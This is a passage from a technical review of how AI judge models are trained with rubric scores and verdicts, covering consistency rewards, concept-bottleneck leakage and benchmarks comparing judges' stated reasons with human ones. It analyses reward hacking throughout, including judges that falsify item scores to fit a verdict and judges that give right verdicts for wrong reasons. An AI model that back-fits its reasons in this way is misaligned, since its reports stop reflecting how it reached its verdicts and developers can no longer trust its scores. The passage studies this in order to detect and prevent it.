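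Even the modified method made many wrong answers look better supported. On MathVision, another mathematics benchmark, correct answers with supporting reasoning rose from 9.1% of outputs to 15.5%, while wrong answers with supporting reasoning rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Most of the increase in supported wrong answers came from answers that had been both wrong and inconsistent. The share of wrong answers with a visible contradiction fell from about two thirds to about a third, so readers have fewer signs that an answer is wrong. The paper elsewhere gives much lower inconsistency rates for this benchmark, perhaps because it counts outputs with no readable answer differently. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong answers with supporting reasoning rose only from 21.0% to 22.7%. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

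A stronger checker may not help. When Cao and colleagues replaced their classifier with GPT-4o-mini for one task, inconsistency fell further, from 7.4% to 6.0%, but accuracy also fell by 2.9 points and the share of consistent wrong answers rose.

### Paying the bonus only for correct verdicts

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, train a judge that compares two answers to a question about an image. During training, they often saw it argue that the second answer was better and then choose the first. They blame the reward for the result, which reinforces bad reasoning whenever the final choice happens to be right. They added a consistency check, but worried that a separate bonus would let the judge earn a high reward for a wrong choice and lead it to value consistency too much. So they multiplied the bonus by the result:

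reward = result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format

Each term is 1 or 0. An output in the right format earns 2.0 if it is correct and consistent, 1.5 if it is correct but inconsistent, and 0.5 if it is wrong, whether or not it is consistent. If the consistency bonus were added regardless of correctness, a wrong but consistent output would earn 1.0.

The judge can still earn 2.0 by back-fitting, since the formula has no term for how it arrived at its reasons. In the rice illustration, suppose people prefer the original answer to the one that asks for personal data. Honest item scores give totals of 5.0 and 8.9, because none of the four criteria covers privacy. If the consistency check asks whether the totals favour the chosen answer, the judge has these options:

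| Output (invented illustration) | Totals reported | Result | Consistency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the original answer, honest item scores | 5.0 and 8.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chooses the answer that asks for data, honest item scores | 5.0 and 8.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chooses the original answer, lowers the other's item scores | 5.0 and 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The judge gets the highest reward, 2.0, by falsifying the item scores. When the list of criteria is adequate, honest scores can also earn 2.0, but invented scores that favour the same answer get the same bonus.

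Multiplying by the result also means that if the judge gets every attempt at a comparison wrong, all the well-formatted attempts earn 0.5, and training doesn't push the judge towards consistency or honesty on that comparison. This at least avoids teaching the judge to produce well-supported mistakes. Unlike an ordinary bonus or penalty, the design also needs a trusted label for every training example.

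A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, checks whether the reasoning matches the choice. Zhang and colleagues' judge started from the same model, so the two may miss some of the same errors.

### Checking meaning instead of arithmetic

The checks by Zhang and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues test whether written reasoning agrees with an answer, not whether item scores add up to a total. A judge could write a persuasive paragraph for its choice, attach item scores that favour a different answer, and still pass unless the checker happened to read the scores. An arithmetic check has the opposite weakness. It uses only the scores, so it would accept a 7 for accuracy beside a sentence saying that the storage time is wrong.

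Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, test agreement by making the model use its reasoning again. The model answers a multiple-choice question about an image or video. The researchers then shuffle the options, give the model its original reasoning and ask for a second answer. Their method, ACRE, adds a term to the reward that depends on both answers:

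| First and second answers | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Same, both correct | α₁, the highest |
| Different, one correct | α₂ |
| Same, both wrong | α₃ |
| Different, both wrong | 0 |

On MathVista, ordinary GRPO training lowered the share of outputs whose reasoning matched the answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, from 85.2% to 81.3%. With ACRE, the share was 87.5%. On MMVU, a set of questions about videos, shuffling the answer options left the model's answer unchanged in 49.8% of cases with ordinary GRPO and 74.6% with ACRE. Many of the failures had a trivial cause, since reasoning that ends with "the answer is (C)" points to a different option once the order changes.

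Shuffling is a stronger test than reading the output, but the model can still see the video when it answers again, so it may reach the same answer without using the reasoning. A version for rubric judges could keep the item scores, hide the response and ask for the verdict again. This would test whether the verdict follows from the scores, but back-fitted scores would pass easily because they already imply the verdict.

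*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels. The judge writes a critique of two responses and a verdict, coded as −1 if it prefers the first and +1 if it prefers the second. The researchers average the current verdicts over several outputs for the same pair, add the average of the labels from earlier rounds, and use the sign of the sum as the correct answer. Suppose five of eight current verdicts favour the first response, so the current verdicts average −0.25, and the earlier labels average 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so training rewards the three outputs that favour the second response.

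An output scores 1 if it matches this label and −1 if it contradicts it. It gets a further 0.1 if it matches and its critique is among those most similar in meaning to the other critiques of the same pair. The bonus measures whether the judge gives similar reasons each time, but does not compare those reasons with the verdict or the responses. If the judge favors smooth prose every time, its critiques will resemble one another for that reason. The method still improved Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, and the critique bonus accounted for 1.3 points of that gain. Reinforcement learning with human labels reached 72.5%.

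### Discarding inconsistent examples

The loosest design leaves the reward alone and filters the data. A developer collects example judgments, removes those in which the items and the verdict disagree, and trains the judge to imitate the rest:

keep an example only if the item totals favour the response that people preferred

Jiang and colleagues filter their supervised training data to remove examples whose item scores contradict the verdict. The trained judge can still contradict itself, but it has fewer examples of contradiction to copy.

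Some filters examine only the verdict. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) shows a language model a preferred and a rejected response and asks it to write criteria that explain the difference. The same model then uses the criteria to predict which response people preferred. If there are only two responses, the criteria are kept when the prediction is right. With a longer ranked list, the criteria must predict at least half of the pairs correctly, and only the correctly predicted pairs stay in the data. This removes criteria that lead to the wrong preference, but it does not test whether the model applied each criterion properly or used the criteria at all.

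Filtering can also favour back-fitted examples. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a judge of AI-generated and AI-edited images. The judge writes its own criteria and weights, scores two images from 0 to 4 on each criterion, and prefers the image with the higher weighted sum. To make the training examples, they gave a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, both images and the human preference, and asked it for criteria, weights and scores. They then discarded any example whose weighted sums contradicted that preference.

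The researchers told the stronger model which image was preferred so that its own mistakes about this would not limit the quality of the data. But a model that knows the right verdict before it scores anything can easily back-fit its scores, and the filter removes the examples whose scores disagree with the verdict. In the rice illustration, where the criteria are fixed, the filter would reject the honest totals of 5.0 and 8.9 and accept the falsified 5.0 and 4.0. The risk is smaller in Kan and colleagues' setting, because the model can add a criterion for whatever the others miss.

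### Giving the items their own labels

After the imitation stage, Kan and colleagues train their judge with GRPO and give each criterion its own target. The reward compares the difference between the two images' scores on a criterion with the difference in the reference example:

b = 1 − |judge's difference − reference difference| / 8

reward = w₁b₁φ₁ + … + wₙbₙφₙ

The factor φ is 1 if the judge's and the reference's score differences favour the same image, 0.6 if exactly one difference is zero, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images. Suppose the reference scores on one criterion are 4 and 2. A judge that gives 3 and 2 receives 0.875 for that criterion before weighting, and a judge that gives 2 and 3 receives about 0.06. Unlike a reward for the verdict alone, this reward falls when the judge gets a criterion wrong but still picks the right image. Because it depends only on differences, it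 doesn't change when an impression raises both images' scores equally. The reference scores also come from the model that already knew the verdict.

Human item labels avoid that last problem. They are familiar from automated essay scoring, where some collections of student essays have human scores for traits such as organisation and word choice as well as for the whole essay. A trait-aware model can learn to match both by minimising, for example,

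loss = (V − V*)² + (s₁ − s₁*)² + … + (sₙ − sₙ*)²

where the starred values are the human scores. If people gave the rice answer 3, 6, 8 and 4 and an overall 5, the honest output has a loss of 0. The same item scores with a verdict of 8 have a loss of 9. The back-fitted output, with 7, 9, 10 and 5 and a verdict of 8, has a loss of 39, although a coherence penalty would treat it as perfect. Rewards for matching the reasons that people wrote down apply the same idea to text.

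This loss has no coherence penalty for item scores that disagree with the overall score. If the human item scores agree with the human overall scores, a model that learns both well will produce scores that agree too. If people gave item scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 to the answer that asks for personal data, but an overall score of 2, the model will learn to reproduce that mismatch. Adding a coherence penalty would push its scores away from the human ones.

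This approach requires four more human scores for every response in the illustration, and the graders have to score each trait honestly. If they adjust trait scores to fit a grade, as Sadler's university teachers did with criterion levels, the model will learn back-fitted scores from them.

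## Which side gives way when items and verdict disagree

A judge can satisfy a coherence constraint by changing its verdict, its item scores or both. Which one changes depends largely on how strongly the training labels constrain each. A toy model expresses this as a formula that a developer can use before training. The model treats training as a search for the lowest-loss way to close the gap between items and verdict, although real training doesn't work that way.

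### A toy model of the adjustment

In the rice illustration, the honest item scores s₀ are 3, 6, 8 and 4, which total 5.0, and the judge's verdict v₀ is 8. Suppose that the people who labelled the training data also liked the smooth prose and gave the answer an 8. The toy model assumes that training finds the verdict v and item scores s that minimise

λ(v − w·s)² + a(v − v₀)² + b‖s − s₀‖²

Here w·s is the weighted total and ‖s − s₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the items. The first term is the coherence penalty. The numbers a and b set the size of the penalties for moving the verdict and the items, respectively, from their starting values.

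Let p be the number of points by which the verdict falls, q the number by which the weighted total rises, and r the gap that remains. The original gap was 3, so p + q + r = 3. Many changes to the items would raise the total by q. The cheapest one changes each item in proportion to its weight, because a point of accuracy adds four times as much to the total as a point of tone. Each item then rises by qwᵢ/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the expression becomes

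λr² + ap² + (b/‖w‖²)q²

At the minimum, shifting a little of the gap from one term to another cannot lower the cost. This requires λr = ap = (b/‖w‖²)q, so p is proportional to 1/a and q to ‖w‖²/b. The items' share of the adjustment is therefore

q / (p + q) = (‖w‖²/b) / (1/a + ‖w‖²/b)

Increasing λ, the strength of the coherence penalty, closes more of the gap between the verdict and the item scores, but it doesn't change how the adjustment is divided between them.

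With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, ‖w‖² is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. If λ is large enough to close the gap completely, the toy model gives these results:

| Toy model (invented illustration) | Items' share | Verdict | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items fixed | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| a = b | 23% | 5.7 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
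| a = 10b | 75% | 7.25 | 6.0 | 8.25 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| Verdict fixed | 100% | 8.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

When the penalties for changing the verdict and the items are equal, changing the verdict closes most of the gap, because raising the total through the items means changing several scores. When the penalty for changing the verdict is ten times as large, the accuracy score doubles. With the verdict fixed at 8, the smallest change to the items that matches it is +4, +3, +2 and +1, which gives the back-fitted scores of 7, 9, 10 and 5.

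Accuracy changes most in every row where any item score changes. Developers give the largest weights to the criteria they care about most, so back-fitting with the smallest possible change to the item scores most distorts the scores they most need to trust.

Labels for a heavily weighted criterion are therefore especially useful. If they keep accuracy at 3, the total can't exceed 7.2 even if every other item gets a 10, so the judge has to lower its verdict or leave some gap between the total and the verdict. Labels for tone alone would hardly help, since raising the other three items could supply nearly all of the missing points.

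The items' share also depends on the length of the list if the training penalty adds up the squared changes to all the items. With 20 equally weighted criteria, ‖w‖² is only 0.05, and the items' share when a = b falls to about 5%. If the developer averages the squared changes instead, the penalty for changing each item is a twentieth as large, and the share is 50% however long the list is.

In practice, a is often much larger than b. Zhang and colleagues' judge and Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage had labels only for which response was preferred, so only the judge's existing scoring tendencies kept the item scores from shifting. If b were zero, the whole adjustment would be made to the item scores, whatever the value of a.

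Firm verdict labels are harmless if they are right and the criteria are complete. If the labellers had given the rice answer a 5, training on that label would have moved the verdict towards the honest total and left the item scores alone. The item scores give way when the labels favour a verdict that honest scores cannot produce, because the labellers made a mistake or the list of criteria omits something they considered.

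### What GRPO reinforces

The toy model adjusts the verdict and each item separately, but GRPO does not. It gives each sampled output one advantage, based on how its reward compares with the group's average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the reward depends only on the finished output, every token (a word or part of a word) in that output gets the same advantage. So when a judge's verdict earns an above-average reward, the judge becomes more likely to repeat the item scores that came with it, whether or not they contributed to the verdict.

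Suppose that the judge writes its item scores first and produces four outputs for the rice answer. An output earns 1 point if its verdict equals the label and another if its verdict equals its weighted total. These are the advantages before any division by the standard deviation:

| Output (invented illustration) | Item scores | Verdict | Advantage if the label is 8 | Advantage if the label is 5 |
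|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest items, matching verdict | 3, 6, 8, 4 | 5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Honest items, higher verdict | 3, 6, 8, 4 | 8 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Back-fitted items | 7, 9, 10, 5 | 8 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Halo | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | +0.5 | 0 |

If the label is 8, both outputs with honest item scores do worse than average, so training makes those scores less likely and the other two sets of scores more likely. If the label is 5, one output with the honest scores does well and the other does badly, so training's effects on those scores cancel. Training then changes the verdict that follows them, making 5 more likely and 8 less likely. The same algorithm and constraint can therefore change either the item scores or the verdict, depending on the label.

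Even without the label, the coherence reward would favour some item scores over others. The advantages would be +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. The honest item scores appear in the first two outputs and get a net push of −0.5, not because anything was wrong with them but because the verdict in the second output didn't match them. Training does teach the judge to follow those scores with a 5, but until the judge has learned that, training also favours item scores that the judge already tends to match.

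*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several methods that divide credit more finely, including one that splits an output into segments and gives each its own advantage. *DRACO* (2026) trains agents on long tasks, using rubric checks that cite particular steps. In one seven-step run, ordinary GRPO would have given every step an advantage of 1.0, whereas DRACO gave the two best-rated steps three times as much influence as the two worst-rated. However, the two best-rated steps' high ratings came from a single check that covered six steps.

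A developer could similarly give each item score its own advantage. But this requires evidence about whether that score is right, which a verdict label does not provide.

### The effect of order and existing habits

A language model writes its item scores and verdict one after another, so the later one has to fit the earlier one. If the item scores come first, the judge can write a verdict that matches them, as Liao and colleagues' judges almost always did. Rewarding the correct verdict then mainly changes the item scores.

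If the judge writes the verdict first, only the item scores can still be adjusted to match it. Suppose the judge has written a verdict of 8 and honest scores of 3, 6 and 8 for the first three criteria. These contribute 4.6 points to the total, so tone would have to score 34 out of 10 to supply the remaining 3.4. A judge that reliably passes the check in this order must therefore take the verdict into account from the first item onwards.

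The toy model also penalizes changes by their size, whereas GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the judge produces. In squared distance, the back-fitted scores of 7, 9, 10 and 5 are closer to the honest ones than 8, 8, 8 and 8 are (30 against 45). But a judge that already tends to give similar scores on every criterion will produce four 8s far more often than a carefully varied set, so its easiest way to satisfy the constraint is to strengthen this halo effect. The exact pattern of +4, +3, +2 and +1 is therefore a poor target for an audit, but the broader prediction that weakly held items will move towards a firmly held verdict doesn't depend on that pattern.

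### Concept bottleneck models

Image classifiers provide the best-studied parallel. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and another that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The concepts correspond to item scores and the label to the verdict, so the arrangement is like having software compute a judge's verdict from its item scores.

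Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

| Training | How the model learns to predict concepts | How it learns to predict the label |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | From concept labels | From the true concepts |
| Sequential | From concept labels | Afterwards, from the predicted concepts |
| Joint | From concept labels and final labels together | At the same time, from the predicted concepts |

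Joint training minimises

label loss + β × concept loss

The weight β has the same effect as the ratio b/a in the toy model. As β approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As β grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training, in which the final labels don't affect the concepts.

Joint training lets the model alter its version of the concepts to improve the label, and this seemed to work well. On birds, it misidentified 19.9% of the species, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training. Its average error on the concepts was no worse, at 3.1% against 3.4%. On x-rays, joint and sequential training predicted the grade equally well. Checking only the accuracy of the concepts and labels would not have revealed a problem.

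Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, found a reason by removing nine of the ten x-ray concepts. A single clinical sign should predict the arthritis grade poorly. The researchers tried each sign in turn and measured the typical error in the grade, where lower is better:

| Source of the single concept | Typical error across the ten signs |
|---|---|
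| True value | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 |

With just one concept, joint training did almost as well as with all ten, where its error was 0.42. For one sign, predicting the grade from the true value gave an error of 0.80, while using the jointly trained score gave 0.44, so the score must have carried information about arthritis that the sign itself does not contain. These signs do predict the grade, but only weakly, and the researchers note that the result depends on β. Still, the final labels changed what the model's concept scores meant, even though it had concept labels throughout training.

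### How information leaks into the scores

Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, says that it occurs when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the label. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a judge, leakage would mean that the reported accuracy score predicts the verdict better than the response's real accuracy does. A score can also leak information about other concepts. If the clarity score reveals more about accuracy than real clarity does, the judge has something like halo.

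The inequality can miss leakage when the judge is inaccurate, because random errors in a score reduce the information it carries about the verdict and can hide the leaked information. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) instead measures I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the model's score gives about the label once the true concept is known. In the rice illustration, this would mean taking answers that experts rated equally accurate and checking whether the judge's accuracy scores for them still track its verdicts.

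Leakage does not require joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to say whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that included neither, so the right answer was always no. They then froze that model and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first model's two outputs. The second model should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

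The result was possible because the answers were probabilities, known as soft scores. The first model gave different images slightly different probabilities of being a 4, depending on where they lay relative to its decision boundary. The second model could use those differences to infer something about the image, even though nobody had trained the first model to convey this information.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and had a model predict whether at least two were positive, giving it concepts for only the first two. The true values of those two concepts predict the answer with an AUC of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After joint training, the model's soft scores for the same concepts reached 0.999. Each score also predicted fairly well whether the third number was positive (AUC about 0.75), even though that number was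 independent of the first two. A judge does much the same when it lowers its accuracy and clarity scores because an answer asks for personal data.

The researchers also tried adding a third, unlabelled score to capture the missing concept. It did so only in some runs, and sometimes it held information about the first two concepts instead. Similarly, a rubric's "other considerations" item may not end up capturing what the other items miss after training, although a judge at least gets written instructions about what that item is for.

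Rounding the soft scores to yes or no, which makes them hard scores, can stop this kind of leakage. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the odd-or-even test in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that rounding cut accuracy from 67.3% to 50.5%. With another concept that was easy to learn but carried no information about the label, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 49.5%. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In a test where doubt about the concept was a clue to the label, rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%.

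A test from November 2026 shows how large the difference between soft and hard scores can be. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a whale might get the labels for a bicycle, and then retrained several models. The shuffled labels contained no information about the images, so a model that relied on the meaning of its concepts should have been reduced to guessing. On a set of images in 100 classes, the results were:

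| Model | How it represents concepts | Accuracy with shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free model | Continuous scores | 65.3% |
| Stochastic model | Yes or no, with modelled correlations | 5.0% |
| Hard model | Yes or no | 1.0% |
| Park's latent-class model | Yes or no, with modelled correlations | 1.0% |
| Guessing | | 1.0% |

The label-free model's accuracy was 64.8% with the correct concept labels, and it did just as well when its concepts were nonsense. In a separate test with correct labels, Park replaced 50 of the model's concept scores with values typical of the true answers. This lowered its accuracy to 61.2%, whereas the same kind of correction raised the hard model's from 62.0% to 64.0%.

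The label-free model is an extreme case. It had 892 concepts, and that many continuous numbers can preserve most of the information in an image encoder's output, whatever the concepts are called. Park also had to switch off a filter that normally discards poorly learned concepts, because it would have removed all of them. A developer who left the filter on would have noticed that something was wrong.

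Leakage can also be slight. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents with concept bottlenecks by reinforcement learning in a simulated kitchen. Agents trained jointly earned about as much reward as agents whose concepts the reward could not influence. Replacing the agents' concept estimates with the true values lowered performance very slightly, which suggests little leakage. Distorting the concepts evidently would have done little to increase reward in this task.

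### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, mainly because concept lists are usually incomplete and a model that uses only the listed concepts can't be accurate when some are missing. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a model designed to avoid leakage identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model that also had 500 unlabelled numbers for other information reached 73.3%.

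The second model seemed no worse than the non-leaky model by the usual measures of interpretability. It predicted the listed attributes about as well. Its accuracy rose when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its attributes by hand, and it remained more accurate than the non-leaky model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five numbers that counted most towards each species. Two copies of the non-leaky model, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5.

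These results required a training term that penalises the model for getting the label wrong when all the listed concepts are set to their true values. This encourages the model to keep the extra information separate from the concepts and to keep using the concepts. Without the term, the overlap in the top five fell to 2.0, and correcting the concept values in some leaky models improved their accuracy little or not at all. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage that is well separated from the concepts benign, and accepts that other kinds can do harm, for example when a model is given data unlike its training data.

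The argument supports giving a judge an "other considerations" item, but it's a much weaker defence of back-fitting. In the bird model, the extra information was held in 500 separate numbers and the attribute scores stayed accurate, whereas a back-fitted judge puts the extra information into the accuracy score itself. The 500 numbers were also unlabelled, so a developer could not learn from them why the verdict differed from the items.

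### How far the parallel holds for a language model

The parallel is closest when a judge has labels only for its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage resembles joint training with β set to zero, so the item answers can drift as long as the computed verdicts improve. The drift should be worst on responses for which the list of items is least adequate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that soft scores were particularly useful to a classifier on examples that the true concepts did not distinguish.

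The confidence margins that Jiang and colleagues use to break ties are also soft scores. Two responses can both satisfy a criterion while the judge gives a higher probability to the one it prefers overall. The margin may reflect real doubt about the criterion, a general impression of the response, or both. Training on preferences rewards the judge for either, since each can help it rank the preferred response higher.

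Scores from a stronger model may not adequately replace human item labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested image classifiers that learned concepts from labels supplied by models trained on images and text. Those labels could differ considerably from experts' labels, and the classifiers often predicted the right class from poor concepts. In the toy model, a large b keeps the item scores close to whatever labels the developer supplies, including bad ones.

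The parallel is weaker in other respects. An image classifier learns what "bone spur" means only from its labels, and Mahinpei and colleagues' model had never seen a 4. A language model has learned much about what "accuracy" means before judge training starts. Its b is therefore above zero even without item labels, and it should be harder to train it to call a plainly false answer accurate, though this effect may be weak in small judges like the one Bagaria and colleagues tested. But the same knowledge also lets a language model infer that the items are supposed to add up, and give scores that do so without any training.

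Judges often report whole numbers or yes-or-no answers, which can still encode the verdict even though they have less room for hidden information than long decimals. A verdict from 0 to 10 takes only about 3.5 bits, and a preference between two responses takes 1, compared with almost 8 to identify one of 200 bird species. Four whole-number scores from 0 to 10 can carry nearly 14 bits, and even a single yes-or-no item can carry a pairwise verdict. Park's hard model also had concept labels to learn from, which a judge trained only on verdicts lacks.

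A concept bottleneck model learns how to turn concepts into a label, so it can learn to use almost any pattern hidden in the concept scores. A fixed weighted sum responds only to whether the item scores are too high or too low overall, so leakage in a judge with fixed weights should appear as inflated or deflated scores, which experts could detect by scoring the same responses. A judge that states its own verdict is less restricted because it can also use the response directly, so the item scores don't need to carry the information at all.

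## What training on verdicts does to the reasons a judge gives

In image classifiers, training on the final labels can change what the concept scores mean. The closest evidence from trained judge models comes from judges that give written reasons instead of item scores. These judges compare two responses, list their reasons and then state a preference. Written reasons are an imperfect substitute for item scores because they have no weights and don't add up to a total, but researchers can compare them with the reasons people gave for the same preference.

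### How often a right verdict comes with the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, built a test of this kind called MetaJudge. They started from HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which expert annotators explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague or repeated ones. The researchers kept 1,000 comparisons, which had between three and seven points each. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model scores how fully each human point appears in the list, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad complaint can't earn credit for several. The overall measure is

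rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human points)

One comparison involved adverts for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People noted that the first set left out the product's name, used unsuitable hashtags and broke the limit, and that the second set left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 preferred the second set, as people had, and found three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but found none of them. It praised the second set for a heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters, without counting the characters in either set.

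Across the whole test, too, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. None of the 19 models compared scored much above 0.4, although the strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest. A second person might also miss many of the points, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that most of a judge's reasons are wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call it "deceptive alignment" when a judge gives right verdicts for wrong reasons. In AI safety, the phrase usually describes a model that behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal, and these experiments don't test for hidden goals. Rationale consistency also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a judge could choose a response for its length and then write the reasons that a person would be likely to give.

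*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined only comparisons in which the judge chose the right response. The judge's critique was still flawed in 26.10% of these cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human critique, so some of these critiques may have been sound but different. In one example, a judge described two answers about the French Revolution as factually correct and preferred one for its structure, whereas a person preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

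In the same test on mathematics problems, by contrast, models rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of possible answers. Suppose a model finds sound reasons half the time and then always answers correctly, and otherwise guesses at random. With two options, half of its guesses are right, so guesses make up a third of its right answers. That share falls to about 8% for a whole-number verdict from 0 to 10, and to about 0.1% with 1,000 possible answers. A pairwise preference is therefore an especially weak signal of whether the judge assessed the responses properly.

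Asking a language model whether a critique is correct isn't a reliable substitute for comparing the critique with human reasons. Of 49 critiques the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly when asked directly and 92% when it compared their main points with those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly with the first method and 86% with the second.

### Rewarding the verdict alone, or the reasons as well

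Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO, using either the usual 1-or-0 reward for the verdict or a hybrid reward that multiplies it by a score for the reasons:

reward = verdict score × (P₁m₁ + P₂m₂ + …) / number of human points

Here mₖ is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and Pₖ is the share of its first k reasons that match. If people gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match, the score for the reasons is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the first and second reasons match instead, it is 0.5. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts its best reasons first, but it gets no credit for good reasons if its verdict is wrong.

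| Judge | Rationale consistency, general | Rationale consistency, creative writing | Reasons that cite concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.24 | 93.6% |
| Rewarded for verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 45.4% |
| Hybrid reward | 0.37 | 0.25 | 98.7% |

The paper highlights a rise from 25% for the untrained judge to 37% for the hybrid judge. Rewarding verdicts alone lowered the figure to 21%, so the gap between the two trained judges is 16 points, compared with the 12-point rise. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, the hybrid reward mostly prevented a decline.

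The change in the kinds of reasons the judge gave is more striking than the fall in rationale consistency. After training on verdicts alone, about a third of its reasons were claims such as "the code has a logical error", with no location given for the error. Another fifth were general remarks, for example that one response was more detailed. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

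Some of the fall in rationale consistency may come from the researchers instructing GPT-5 to keep only criticisms when it prepared the human points. A judge that switches from criticising one response to praising the other may match fewer of these points, even if its praise is accurate. This would not explain why the judge stopped citing evidence.

A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the decline, because the two judges earned almost identical rewards for their verdicts throughout training. According to the researchers, careful checking had little effect on this reward, so training favoured easier cues that earned about as much.

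The reasons got worse even though the reward for verdicts had no coherence term. The toy model in the previous section leaves out this effect, because its item scores move only to close a gap with the verdict. In a judge trained with a coherence constraint, item scores could get worse in the same way as the reasons did, in addition to any back-fitting.

Rewarding reasons also improved verdicts on new comparisons. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot subtle differences without being misled by style, and JudgeBench consists of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The larger of the two judges scored as follows:

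| Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Hybrid | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The researchers also used each version of this judge to train another language model. The model trained with the hybrid judge scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for the model trained with the verdict-only judge.

Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for good reasons instead of multiplying. A wrong verdict gets a reward of 0, a right verdict gets 1, and a right verdict with a critique close enough to the human one gets 1 + λ. Like Zhang and colleagues' consistency bonus, this one requires a right verdict, but it compares the judge's reasons with human reasons instead of with the judge's own verdict. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its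 seven scores average 63.4%.) The judge's right verdicts came with flawed critiques less often than those of other models of similar size. Its critiques also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 without the bonus, and relied less on stock praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear".

Human reasons were not a complete safeguard. When the reward counted only how many human points a critique covered, the judge learned to write too many criticisms. When the reward also penalized irrelevant criticisms, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same criticism. The researchers had to instruct the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

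Collecting human reasons for every comparison is expensive, so the same researchers also trained a second model to predict the reward where no human critique was available. Its predictions became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, unless they kept retraining it alongside the judge. Giving the bonus on the comparisons that had human critiques, and rewarding only verdicts on the rest, worked worse than never giving it. They suspect the two rewards conflicted. A developer who has item labels for only part of the training data may have a similar problem.

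### Whether valid or consistent reasons make the difference

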